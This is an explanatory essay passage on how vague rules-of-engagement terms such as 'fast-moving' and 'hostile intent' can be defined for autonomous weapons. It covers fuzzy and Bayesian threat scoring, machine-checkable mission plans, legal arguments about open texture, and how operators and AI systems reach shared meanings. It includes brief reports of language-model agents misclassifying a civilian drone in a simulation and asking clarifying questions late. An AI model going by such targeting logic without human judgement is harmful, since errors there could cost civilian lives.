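chance of being hostile. If a self-test then shows that the equipment is faulty, the probability falls back to 10%, because nobody would have been able to answer. A fuzzy rule such as "no answer means a higher threat" would keep the score up unless somebody had written another rule for faulty equipment.

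In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) built a network for air defence that could work with imperfect observations, and tried it on an invented scenario. In a separate comparison that year, they found that Bayesian networks and fuzzy rules each had advantages and drawbacks, and thought a hybrid looked promising.

The main trade-off is that a Bayesian network needs a starting rate of attacks, while fuzzy rules do without one and so cannot give the chance of an attack. The starting rate makes a large difference when attackers are rare, but such figures are not always available, which is partly why Das chose fuzzy rules. Fuzzy rules are also easier to extend. *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier* reports complaints from practitioners that adding a rule to a Bayesian system forces them to redo the earlier ones so that the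 probabilities still sum to one.

Statements in a network must also be either true or false, such as "This aircraft will fire within two minutes". "This aircraft is a high threat" is neither until someone defines "high threat", so a network that includes it without a definition may give a precise probability for a vague statement.

Bhutia and colleagues use a method related to the Bayesian approach in which evidence can support a group of possibilities without being divided among them. Their system can therefore answer "bomber or airliner" when the two look alike on radar. They compared two rules for combining evidence from three classifiers over time. The system identified 85% of targets correctly with the standard rule and 88% with their own, which assigns conflicting evidence to such groups. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts "bomber or airliner" as correct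 for either aircraft.

When new evidence about intent differs from the accumulated judgement by more than a set amount, the system discards the old judgement and starts again, whereas the Navy officers stuck to their first guess. Starting again could have helped when the crew had already taken an airliner for a fighter. But a short burst of bad data might also erase a correct judgement.

The system's 93% accuracy on intent is less impressive than it sounds, because its rules for predicting intent test for almost the same things that Bhutia and colleagues used to define an attack. They generated the flights themselves and counted a target as attacking when it pointed at the defending aircraft and approached it. The simulated airliners also fly at no more than 105 metres per second, less than half a real airliner's usual cruising speed.

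### Whose curve is it?

The curve for "fast" usually comes from the people who will use the word. An interviewer can ask many officers whether each of a series of speeds is fast, and use the share who say yes as the degree for that speed. The interviewer can also ask each officer to rate how fast every speed is on a scale from 0 to 1. A quicker method is to ask for two numbers, the speed below which an aircraft is never fast and the speed above which it always is, and draw a straight line from 0 at the first to 1 at the second. The question must name a comparison class, such as aircraft near a coast. The interviewer should also shuffle the speeds, because an officer who has just considered a missile may call the next aircraft slow.

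A poll and a rating scale can give the same number for different reasons. In a poll, a score of 0.5 for "fast" may mean that half the officers are sure the aircraft is fast and half are sure it isn't. On a rating scale, it may mean they all consider the aircraft a borderline case. A commander would want to know which, because only the first group still needs a common definition.

Jerry Mendel, an American engineer known for his work on fuzzy systems, argues that words mean different things to different people, so a single curve implies more agreement than there is. His remedy is to give the curve a band, wide where people disagree and narrow where they agree. Engineers call the result a type-2 fuzzy set. Suppose three officers give these limits for "fast":

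| Officer | Never fast below | Always fast above | Degree at 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 m/s | 300 m/s | 0.50 |
| Second | 120 m/s | 360 m/s | 0.33 |
| Third | 80 m/s | 200 m/s | 1.00 |

Track A's average degree of "fast" is 0.61, but the officers' definitions give values from 0.33 to 1. If the officers agree that its degree of "close" is 0.75, then its degree of "fast and close" ranges from 0.33 to 0.75 if we take the minimum of the two values, and from 0.25 to 0.75 if we multiply them. A machine set to raise an alert at 0.4 should not decide this case alone, because some of the officers' definitions would trigger the alert and others would not. It can refer the track to the operator, with the reason.

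Averaging hides this kind of disagreement. Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target by which to engage first. The answers varied widely, and the researchers took the average and median rankings, which they present as a way to reduce differences between people. This produces one consistent list, but an operator whose own ranking is far from the average will find the machine's choices as odd as before. A wide band could also have a practical cause that a discussion might reveal, such as officers having served on ships with different weapons.

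### A decision brings the line back

A crew either fires a missile or does not, so somebody has to choose the score at which to act. Critics can fairly say that this brings back the line the graded definition was meant to remove. The US rules also authorise self-defence when hostile intent exists and make no provision for degrees of it, such as 0.6. The curves have cutoffs of their own as well. In the example, an aircraft at 100 metres per second is not fast at all and one at 101 is slightly fast, and that boundary is no easier to justify than a single threshold.

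Supporters of graded definitions usually reply that a score shows how close a case is to the threshold. This is most useful when a definition has several conditions. A fixed rule with six conditions treats a track that misses one of them by 1 metre per second the same as a track that misses all six. With a score, the operator can see that the first track almost meets the definition and spend the available time on it. Each response can have its own cut-off score, as with fixed thresholds.

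The reply is weaker for a single measurement, because an operator who sees "199" beside a threshold of 200 already knows the case is close. The score can even hide information, since aircraft at 300 and 600 metres per second both score 1 on the example's curve. If the machine fires automatically at 0.4, nobody will use the difference between 0.41 and 0.95.

The officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted preferred the labels "high", "medium" and "low" to a number, because they felt that threat was a fuzzy concept and that a figure implied false accuracy. The proposed display used these labels, although the algorithm behind it still rated threat from 1 to 7. The label can switch back and forth near either of the two cut-offs, as it does at a fixed threshold. The designers reduced this problem by adding a graph of the rating's history with all seven levels, so an operator can see whether a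 new "high" follows a jump or a slow drift.

Some tasks need only a ranking. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trains software to choose which drone each weapon should target to keep the total damage low. It doesn't define "threat", because every drone in the simulation is an attacker heading for a protected zone and the software only has to decide which to stop first.

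Ranking objects by urgency is dangerous when some of them are harmless, because a harmless object can still come next on the list. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) gives examples from a simulated perimeter defence run by language models. A cheaper model called one contact the "next most urgent" because it would cross the perimeter in 18.1 seconds, and assigned a defender to it. A stronger model classified the same contact as a civilian camera drone that no defender should pursue. These selected examples do not show how often either model is right, but the cheaper model's choice would be wrong even if its 18.1-second estimate were exact. A ranking therefore needs a test that can exclude an object altogether.

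## Writing rules for machines, and the limits of definition

A threshold or a score can define a single word, such as "fast-moving". A rule of engagement combines several such words with a permission or a ban, and it has to work alongside other rules. Programmers can write whole rules in a form that a machine can check, but they usually leave the vague words for somebody else to define.

### A mission plan that software can check

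*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon. The method grew out of two decades of work on robots, including sea trials with robot submarines. Its software is modelled on the chain of command on a ship. The lowest level carries out orders such as "Left rudder 30 degrees". The middle level runs scripted tasks, such as searching an area. The top level chooses the next task, as a captain would, and most ethical rules apply there.

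At the top level, a mission is a chart of goals, and each goal has three exits. A vehicle that succeeds moves on to the next goal, and one that fails permanently usually aborts the mission. If the vehicle detects that continuing would break an ethical rule or an order, it takes the third exit and switches to a different goal, such as consulting a commander before using lethal force.

The team translates this chart into an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and their relations, from which software can draw conclusions. The relation "canExecute" means that a vehicle can complete a given goal, and "canIdentify" means that it can recognise when it is about to violate a given constraint. Software can then prove that no path through the chart lets a vehicle violate a constraint. Testing alone could not show this, because it covers only the paths that somebody tries.

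The proof assumes "canIdentify", however. Brutzman and colleagues leave the conditions that signal an "imminent" violation outside the model, for others to develop separately. Here "imminent" describes a breach of a rule, not an attack. Suppose the constraint is "Do not fire on a vessel that shows no hostile intent." The proof succeeds once someone has recorded that the vehicle can identify violations, even if the vehicle cannot tell an attack boat from a fishing boat. A vehicle that recognises 95% of approaching violations and meets 20 of them has a chance of $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of recognising them all.

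The ontology language also treats anything unstated as unknown rather than false, which could surprise a commander. For example, if the rule is that every strike has an approving officer and the plan names none, the software may infer that some unnamed officer exists instead of reporting an error. The team was exploring another language to avoid such problems.

### From a sentence to running code

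*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) implements rules of engagement in working code, though for defending computer networks. In its design, one program detects an attack and another plans a response. REGARD then checks each planned action against a set of rules before a further program carries it out.

One of their example rules protects a name server, a computer that translates website names into numerical addresses. The table shows how the rule changes from a sentence into a program.

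| Stage | Form of the rule | What somebody had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Do not let any source open a connection to the name server | The decision to forbid this |
| Fields | Source: any. Action: open a connection. Target: the server. Verdict: deny | The server's address, and the response "close the connection" |
| Patterns | Three pieces of text that must all appear in the planned action | The exact spelling of each |
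| Python program | If all three appear, return "closed" | What to do if no rule matches |

The finished rule contains no vague words. Its label refers to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with traffic, but the rule does not measure traffic. A separate detection program has to decide what counts as an "attack", the hardest word to define, and REGARD does not check that decision.

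The translation also introduced errors. "Any source" became an asterisk, which the pattern language treats as an ordinary character. The demonstration works because the program first replaces one particular sender's address with an asterisk. A request from any other address would not match the rule. In a separate rule for a firewall, the target's address ends in 10 in the specification but in 20 in the Python code.

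Neither error changes the result, because REGARD denies any action that matches no rule. If two rules conflict, the more restrictive one applies. These defaults are sensible when the main danger is that a defence program deletes the wrong files, but they would be dangerous for a ship's last defence against missiles, as when the *Stark* was hit with its gun on standby.

### Turning "excessive" into a number

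In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a paper for a 2022 workshop, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers sketch a targeting system that would apply the legal tests a commander applies when choosing a target and a weapon. Nobody has built it, and they make no claim about how well its parts would work.

One test is proportionality. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Let $IH$ be the incidental harm from an attack and $MA$ the military advantage. The attack passes the test if

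$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p,$$

where $p$ is the point at which harm becomes excessive. The formula looks complete, but each part of the legal sentence has become an input.

| Part of the rule | Input | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| "Expected" | The probability of each possible result | A prediction program |
| Harm to civilians | A score for each result | People who label examples, and a model trained on their labels |
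| Military advantage | A score for each result | The same, in light of the commander's goals |
| "Excessive" | The limit $p$ | Nobody yet |

Suppose an attack has a harm score of 2 and an advantage score of 8, which gives a ratio of 0.25. It is lawful if the limit $p$ is 0.3 and unlawful if $p$ is 0.2. If a more optimistic group of labellers had scored the advantage at 12, the ratio would be 0.17 and the attack would be lawful under either limit. So $p$ can't be interpreted without the scale that the labellers used, and changing the labellers can change which attacks the rule allows even if $p$ stays the same.

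The other formulas need interpretation too. One covers a choice between targets that offer a "similar" advantage, where the law requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. The program needs a threshold for how close two scores must be to count as similar. If they aren't similar, the legal rule does not apply, but the formula as printed still selects the second target.

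A third formula, meant to minimise harm, selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. If one attack has harm 1 and advantage 4, and another has harm 2 and advantage 10, it selects the second, which harms civilians more. A commander may sometimes lawfully make that choice, if the less harmful attack would sacrifice too much advantage, but the formula makes it whether or not that condition is met.

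Kwik and colleagues keep the legal tests visible, but the estimates fed into them may come from neural networks. An investigator could therefore see which test an attack passed and with what scores. That is better than a single unexplained verdict, but the investigator still couldn't see why a network gave, say, an advantage score of 8.

### The case that some words resist definition

A deeper objection is that no definition written in advance will suit every case, even with every blank filled in. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Laws have to refer to classes of people, acts and things, so they work only if people can recognise particular cases as members of those classes.

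Hart's best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers roller skates is less clear. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Hart's view that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra of uncertainty".

Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". It differs from the ordinary vagueness of "fast-moving", where we know in advance that some speeds will be borderline. An open-textured word may fit every known case and become uncertain only when a new kind of case appears. Suppose a navy defines a hostile act as firing a weapon at a ship. An unmanned boat then drifts across the ship's path and releases ropes that jam its propeller. Nobody has fired anything, and more accurate measurements would not settle whether this was a hostile act.

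The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought the problem went further, because a rule's wording alone never settles a case. Readers also rely on the rule's purpose. He imagined citizens who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the ban was hardly meant for a memorial that never moves.

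Applied to machines, these ideas lead to an argument in four steps:

1. Rules meet cases that their drafters did not foresee.
2. Applying a rule to such a case means weighing context that no list captures.
3. A machine applies only what people specified or what it learned.
4. So a machine cannot apply such rules in the way they require.

Two works on the law of war support the second step. Schieman points to a treaty provision that requires armed forces to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. The provision could be very restrictive or forbid little, depending almost entirely on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Rules also depend on each other and on history. A 1907 ban on killing enemies "treacherously" has come to prohibit assassination, which a reader could not work out from the word alone.

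The other work is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross issued in October 2025 and updated in 2026. It argues that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective require judgement about context and values, and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

### Limits on place, time and target

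People can make unforeseen cases rarer by restricting where a machine operates, for how long and against what. Suppose surprises occur at random, at a rate of $r$ per square kilometre per hour. The chance of at least one in an area $A$ over a time $t$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rAt}.$$

If there is one surprise per 1,000 square kilometres per hour, a machine that patrols 100 square kilometres for ten hours has a 63% chance of meeting one. A machine that patrols 10 square kilometres for an hour has a 1% chance.

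The ICRC reasons similarly. It observes that armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and it wants a treaty to make such limits compulsory. It would ban the use of autonomous weapons against people, because human behaviour in war varies endlessly and a person's legal status can change within moments, for instance if they surrender. So even on the ICRC's account, the first step of the argument is much stronger for some targets than for others.

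The formula has a weakness, though, because nobody can directly measure the rate of unforeseen events. Exercises give some idea of that rate, but an enemy will look for surprises that the exercises missed. A narrow task doesn't guarantee safety either. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was stationary and defending itself against a single type of missile.

### Whether every new case needs judgement

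The second step assumes that a machine has to resolve each new case. Often it could hold fire and refer the case to the operator. It would then only need to detect that the case is unusual, which is easier than deciding how to respond.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) discusses a related design, in which the weapon breaks off an attack as soon as it detects a risk to civilians, so it never has to apply the difficult legal test of whether the harm would be excessive. This is less technically demanding, but the weapon would pass up many lawful attacks. It would also have trouble avoiding damage to civilian property, which is found in more places than civilians are.

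Holding fire works badly in two situations. The first is when a missile is about to hit the ship, because waiting is also a decision and may be the worst one. The second is when an unforeseen case looks ordinary. The Tornado matched the computer's profile of a missile, so nothing prompted the software to request help. Fuller's truck is similar. A vehicle detector would identify it with complete confidence, but the doubt is about whether the rule should apply at all.

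Drafters can reduce this problem by recording the purpose of a rule. For example, an order might say to engage any boat that comes within 500 metres "in order to stop attacks on the ship". A lifeboat drifting at 400 metres meets the condition, but a person would see at once that sinking it does not serve the purpose. A rule-based program cannot use the stated purpose unless somebody turns it into further conditions, such as an exception for lifeboats, and those conditions may still miss other cases, such as a raft.

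### What learned models change

The third step is true, but "learned" is a broad term. A rule-based program has only its list, while a language model that has read the order and its purpose can conclude that the lifeboat is not a target, even if no list mentions lifeboats. So a machine may be able to handle context that people could not list.

Schieman considers a version of this reply, that commanders may need only machines that act within the law, whether or not those machines contain the law as explicit rules. He has some sympathy for the idea but raises two objections. One is that trained networks handle cases similar to their training data but struggle with others. This objection, published in February 2024, underrates current language models, which routinely apply written instructions to new situations. It is still a fair warning about a small network trained to recognise six types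 of vehicle.

His other objection has held up better. A machine trained on examples of lawful behaviour might learn "avoid attacking civilians, other things being equal" instead of "never attack civilians". The two rules would produce the same behaviour in nearly every test, so observers could not be sure which one the machine had learned.

Language models may also read the same rule differently on different occasions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity that arises when people write a rule from ambiguity that arises when a system applies it. Even a well-written rule can be read inconsistently in different contexts, and AI agents often struggle to apply simple rules consistently even when nobody is trying to trick them. An unstable reading may be worse for a human operator than a strict one, because the operator can learn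 to allow for strictness.

One possible remedy is to make the machine argue for its interpretation. In *How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021), the computer scientist John Licato proposes that a machine should act on the interpretation whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat. In the lifeboat case, one argument for applying the order is that it covers "any boat" and a lifeboat is a boat. The opposing argument is that the order is meant to stop attacks and a drifting lifeboat isn't attacking. A counterargument might be that attackers have used lifeboats as a disguise, but this would matter only if there were evidence for it.

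The operator could inspect these arguments and supply a missing fact, such as a distress call received ten minutes ago. But someone still has to judge which argument is stronger, and a model can produce a fluent argument for a bad interpretation. The method also takes time, so it would be useful for planning a patrol or reviewing an order, but much less useful when a missile is 40 seconds away.

Flexible interpretation also creates a legal problem. The ICRC argues that a weapon is unlawful if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and is especially concerned about systems whose behaviour changes after activation. A fixed list is easy to predict, but following it would sink the lifeboat. A language model would probably spare the lifeboat, but its users would find it harder to predict how it would treat the next unusual boat. Designers can combine the two approaches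 by letting the model only veto or question attacks that the fixed rule permits, so that its errors could cause a missed attack but not an extra one.

### When people disagree about the rule

The conclusion that machines cannot apply rules "in the way they require" assumes that people know what the rules require, but people disagree on some important points. Before an attack, the attacker has to verify that the target is lawful, and Sari compares how certain the attacker has to be.

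| Source | How certain the attacker has to be |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the treaty | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | No "substantial doubt" |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation |

A machine that required 70% certainty would meet Norway's standard but probably not the commentary's. Trained lawyers apply the rule in at least five ways, so it would be odd to say that the machine could not apply it. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level, because the certainty needed should depend on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do.

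Human soldiers also break rules they understand. Schieman discusses the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2009 that machines need only follow the law better than soldiers do. Machines don't get angry or frightened, and they can be more cautious because they have no life to protect.

This comparison leaves out how errors spread. If a new kind of boat appears, 100 crews will probably read the rule in several ways, and some will hold fire, but 100 ships running the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day. A commander can also ask a crew member for reasons and discipline someone who ignored an order, while it may not be obvious who caused a fault in the software.

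The four-step argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that nobody can guarantee in advance that a machine will interpret a rule acceptably in cases nobody has imagined. The same is true of a new recruit, but a recruit works alongside others and makes one decision at a time. The acceptable level of risk depends on how often such cases arise, how bad an error would be and whether anyone can intervene.

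### Dividing one judgement between operator and machine

The argument also assumes that the machine applies the rule alone. Sari breaks the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether this kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one. Partners can divide these tasks among themselves.

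Sari works through two examples based on Israeli weapons. The Harpy flies to a set area, circles and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of enemy air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The second example is a hypothetical version of the SPICE-250, a bomb that recognises targets by camera. An operator normally assigns a target to each real SPICE-250, but Sari's version would search an area for several kinds of target, such as mobile air defences and artillery, and choose among those it finds.

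| Part of the duty | Harpy | Imagined version of the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Machine listens for radar signals | Machine searches by camera |
| Assess its reliability | Machine, to a level that people set | Machine, to a level that people set |
| Decide which kinds of object are lawful targets | Operator, before launch | Operator, before launch |
| Confirm that this object is one of them | Machine, from the radar signal itself | Machine, from learned visual features |

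In both cases people define "lawful target" before launch, and the machine determines whether a particular object fits the definition. The Harpy's task is simpler because the signal it detects also defines the category. The camera-guided weapon relies on visual features that stand in for the definition. If it has learned that artillery has tracks and a long barrel, it might mistake an excavator with its arm extended for a gun. If the weapon could revise those features during a mission, it would change the definition the operator approved.

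The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether this division is lawful. The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical tasks but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. It argues that since nobody intervenes after launch, users must assess every possible strike beforehand, for the whole area and period. Sari objects that the duty concerns the specific object attacked, and no such object exists yet when the operator launches the weapon. Taken strictly, the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim.

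The ICRC could answer that if the limits are tight enough, assessing all possible strikes amounts to assessing each one. This is plausible for a Harpy over open sea, where almost anything that transmits like an enemy radar is one, but much less plausible for a weapon searching for artillery among farms and building sites. Sari also limits the role of machines, arguing that the law requires people to take part if they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal.

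On either view, the operator has to define the category and the required certainty before launch. The final match still depends on judgement, even if it is called "technical", because somebody chose the features and the confidence level.

### Leaving a word vague on purpose

Drafters sometimes leave words undefined on purpose. When states negotiated the treaty rule on verifying targets in the 1970s, one draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that targets were military. Britain objected that an absolute duty was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on requiring attackers to do "everything feasible". According to Sari, they also deliberately omitted a list of steps. The ICRC explained at the time that each side should make the rule more precise to suit its own forces. Afghanistan regretted that commanders in the field would get no more specific guidance.

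Drafters use vague terms partly to give commanders discretion. If a captain is ordered to fire on every boat within 500 metres and recognises a lost fishing crew at 450 metres, he or she has to kill them or disobey. An order to respond to "hostile intent" would let the captain wait. The US wording on imminence leaves similar room for judgement. But two captains may then treat the same boat differently, and superiors can blame a captain for a judgement they declined to make themselves.

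Vagueness also makes agreement possible. Norway and France can accept the same treaty even though they require different degrees of certainty. If the negotiators had insisted on a percentage, they might not have agreed on a treaty at all. The phrase "everything feasible" at least rules out attacking without checking. Allies who write joint rules of engagement can use vague wording to compromise in the same way.

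*A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) reports on a UN webinar in which some panellists explained why vague terms cause trouble with engineers. Engineers narrow a term to one meaning so that they can measure it, while lawyers and diplomats may deliberately leave room for interpretation. Participants also noted that diplomats can agree on a text and still disagree about what it requires in practice.

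Negotiations on autonomous weapons show the same pattern. A draft text from June 2026 calls for a level of human judgement and control appropriate to the circumstances. Several delegations have objected that the idea is too vague and that countries understand it differently. Sari supports it but thinks it will remain an "empty shell" until states say which tasks a machine may perform.

A vague term preserves discretion only if a person with authority decides what it means when the case arises. If a machine has to act before anyone can do that, the term needs a specific value in advance. If the commander doesn't set the value, a programmer will, perhaps by accepting the default in a software package, and will then hold discretion that neither the drafters nor the allies expected a programmer to have.

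Allies can keep the vague wording in the shared rule and record each country's interpretation separately. Suppose Norway sets its required certainty at 51% and France sets its at 90%. A target assessed with 70% certainty would meet Norway's threshold but not France's, so their shared software would need data on which country's weapon was about to fire.

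## Reaching a shared meaning and testing it

A machine can store one certainty level for Norway and another for France, but the operator may have a different number in mind. The partners can settle on a meaning by agreeing on it before a mission, correcting misunderstandings as they arise, and changing the machine's definition afterwards. They also need to test whether they agree, because a disagreement can go unnoticed until an unusual aircraft appears.

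### Before, during and after a mission

It is easiest to agree on definitions before an attack. But an operator can read a definition of "fast-moving", find it sensible and still picture different aircraft from the ones it covers. It works better if the operator and the machine label the same recorded tracks separately and then their labels are compared. This can reveal, for example, that the operator labels a crossing aircraft fast because of its ground speed, while the machine does not because its closing speed is low.

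Some differences in meaning will surface only during the mission. In ordinary conversation, a listener asks for clarification about once every 80 seconds, according to *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning* by Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues. Listeners usually point to the exact trouble, as with "Forty-nine what?", and the question and answer together tend to be no longer than the remark that caused the confusion. A machine could be just as specific by asking "Fast over the ground, or fast towards us?" instead of "Please clarify."

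The machine also has to show how it has interpreted the operator's words. With explicit confirmation, it states its interpretation and asks whether that is right. With implicit confirmation, it acts on its interpretation, and the operator can object. Implicit confirmation is quicker, but it may reveal errors late and makes them harder to correct, so it is suitable for moving a camera but not for launching a missile.

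According to Thomaz and colleagues, a machine that replies only "got it" does more harm than one that replies "I don't get it", because the person then believes that they and the machine agree when they may not. A more useful reply would state how the machine interprets the term, such as "Watching for aircraft closing at 250 metres per second or more."

Operators make mistakes about the machine's view as well. In experiments that Thomaz and colleagues summarise, a speaker could see three cups and a listener only two of them. Speakers often said "the middle cup" when the listener saw it as the larger of two. They made this mistake most often under time pressure. An operator might likewise call the fastest track on the screen "the fast one" while the machine is following a faster one that the display has filtered out.

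A correction to a term's meaning made in conversation may last only until the next patrol. In interactive task learning, a person teaches a machine through explanation, demonstration and correction, much as they would a colleague. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that teachers guide learners towards "near misses", examples that just fail to qualify, because these help the learner generalise. If the threshold for "fast-moving" is just above 245 metres per second, an aircraft closing at 245 is a more useful example than one closing at 50.

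The machine also has to learn how far a correction extends. An operator who says "ignore track 313" may mean only that another ship is dealing with it. If the machine learns to ignore all similar aircraft, it has wrongly turned a temporary order into a general rule. If many ships run the same software, somebody with authority should approve the new definition before it spreads to the other ships.

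### A machine that models what its operator knows

Wray and colleagues propose a way for the agent to detect misunderstandings by itself. It would keep three simplified models, called Me, They and We. The Me model contains what the agent believes, what has happened so far, and pointers to the knowledge behind each conclusion. The They model contains what the operator probably knows, allowing for limited attention and fading memory. The We model compares the other two and records where the agent and operator agree and where they may not.

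In the track 313 example, the operator sends hawk1 on patrol instead of having it identify the aircraft. An operator who had noticed the aircraft would be less likely to do that, so the agent becomes less sure that the operator has seen it, even though it is on the screen. The operator and agent may now differ on which task hawk1 should do, and the operator may not know about the aircraft. Asking "Have you seen track 313?" might resolve both differences.

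The agent should not raise every difference it finds, because there could be enough of them to overwhelm the operator. Wray and colleagues want it to be selective but give no formula. One simple rule uses the probability $p$ that the partners really differ, the harm $L$ if nobody corrects the difference, and the cost $c$ of interrupting. The agent speaks up when

$$pL > c.$$

$L$ is zero if the difference would not change what anyone does next. Suppose the operator counts aircraft as fast from 230 metres per second and the machine from 250. Both would call an aircraft at 400 fast, so resolving the difference can wait until after the mission. At 240, only the operator would call it fast, and the difference may decide where the interceptor goes. Interruptions are also more disruptive when the operator is busy, so a question that is worth asking in a quiet period may not be worth asking during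 combat.

*An Integrated Architecture for Common Ground in Collaboration* (Geib, George and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof-of-concept system built on the similar principle that a machine should ask only about a genuine ambiguity that matters. In one search-and-rescue example, a player asks somebody to move the victim in Room 23, and another player picks the victim up. The system should infer that the second player has accepted the request, and can offer directions without asking what the player is doing. The paper works through examples but does not measure whether the system improved team performance.

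Wray and colleagues propose using conversation to deal with the immediate problem and interactive task learning to deal with its cause after the mission. The agent's record of the difference shows the operator what to explain. If the agent was following an old doctrine, for instance, the operator can teach it the new one.

The paper proposes this design but does not test it, so it provides no evidence of how often the agent would guess the operator's beliefs correctly. The design is also weak on vague words, because the agent builds the They model by applying its own task knowledge to what the operator can probably see. If the agent defines "fast" by closing speed, it will assume that the operator does too, and the We model will show agreement even if the operator defines it differently. The agent would discover the difference only when the operator did something unexpected, such as sending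 hawk1 after a crossing aircraft. The three models therefore look better suited to detecting information the operator has missed than to working out how the operator defines a term.

### Machines that ask about vague instructions

Language models differ greatly in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of simulated office work, with information missing from the instructions and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When they asked, GPT-5.2 had already taken an average of 43% of its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had taken 50%. A model that asks this late in a mission may do so after the interceptor has left, though newer models may behave differently.

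Telling a model to ask when it is unsure does not reliably fix this. In experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models that were only prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng instead trained a model with two rewards. The first teaches the model what to ask and depends on how much more likely the right answer becomes after the user replies. The second teaches it when to ask and depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

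A machine that asks often may still ask when it doesn't need to. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. A machine that always asks would score 100% on the first measure but only 50% on the second if half the instructions were complete, and its operator would soon stop reading the questions.

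Better questions can also reduce the number needed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to favour relevant questions that the user could answer when asking about software tasks. The model matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. *LHAW* (2026) measures the improvement in performance per question asked, a metric that would suit a control room.

How readily a machine asks questions depends on both its language model and its harness, the software that supplies the model with information and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests models and harnesses together. The same change to the harness could help one model complete its tasks and hinder another. A navy that updates the harness therefore needs to test the system again, even if the model is unchanged.

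Another test could show whether a machine uses a definition at all. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took 400 decision points from earlier runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving everything else the same. The model could then either act or ask a question. A military version would blank out the definition of "hostile intent". If the machine still labels boats as hostile, it must be relying on something other than the definition its commander approved.

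These experiments are only a partial guide to threat words, because their instructions mostly lack a fact that the user could supply, such as which file to change. An operator asked "How fast is fast?" may have no answer ready and may invent one under pressure. When a word is vague, it is often better for the machine to ask about the current case, for example "Should I treat this aircraft as fast?" The answer settles how to treat that aircraft, and the operator and machine can work out the general rule later.

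### Words for probability

The closest well-studied parallel is the language of probability. "Likely" is vague, governments base serious decisions on it, and researchers can ask anyone to translate it into a number. Threat terms are harder to quantify, since "hostile intent" has no obvious scale from 0 to 100, so any problems with "likely" will probably arise with them too.

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, opens *Words of Estimative Probability* with an officer describing an airfield from reconnaissance photographs. The officer says that its longest runway is 10,000 feet, that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, and that it is "possible" the other side will extend it. The same progression occurs in air defence, from a measured speed to a judgement about what the object is to a prediction of what somebody will do with it. The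 wording becomes less exact as the prediction becomes more important.

In March 1951, Kent's office reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability* recounts how the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%. His colleagues had approved the same sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the odds. When he asked them, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account that Collins quotes in *Words of estimative probability*.

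Kent's remedy was for analysts to use a few expressions of odds consistently and unambiguously. *ICD 203*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now requires US intelligence analysts to choose such terms from one of two sets. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces the probability range for each term.

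| One set of terms | The other set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

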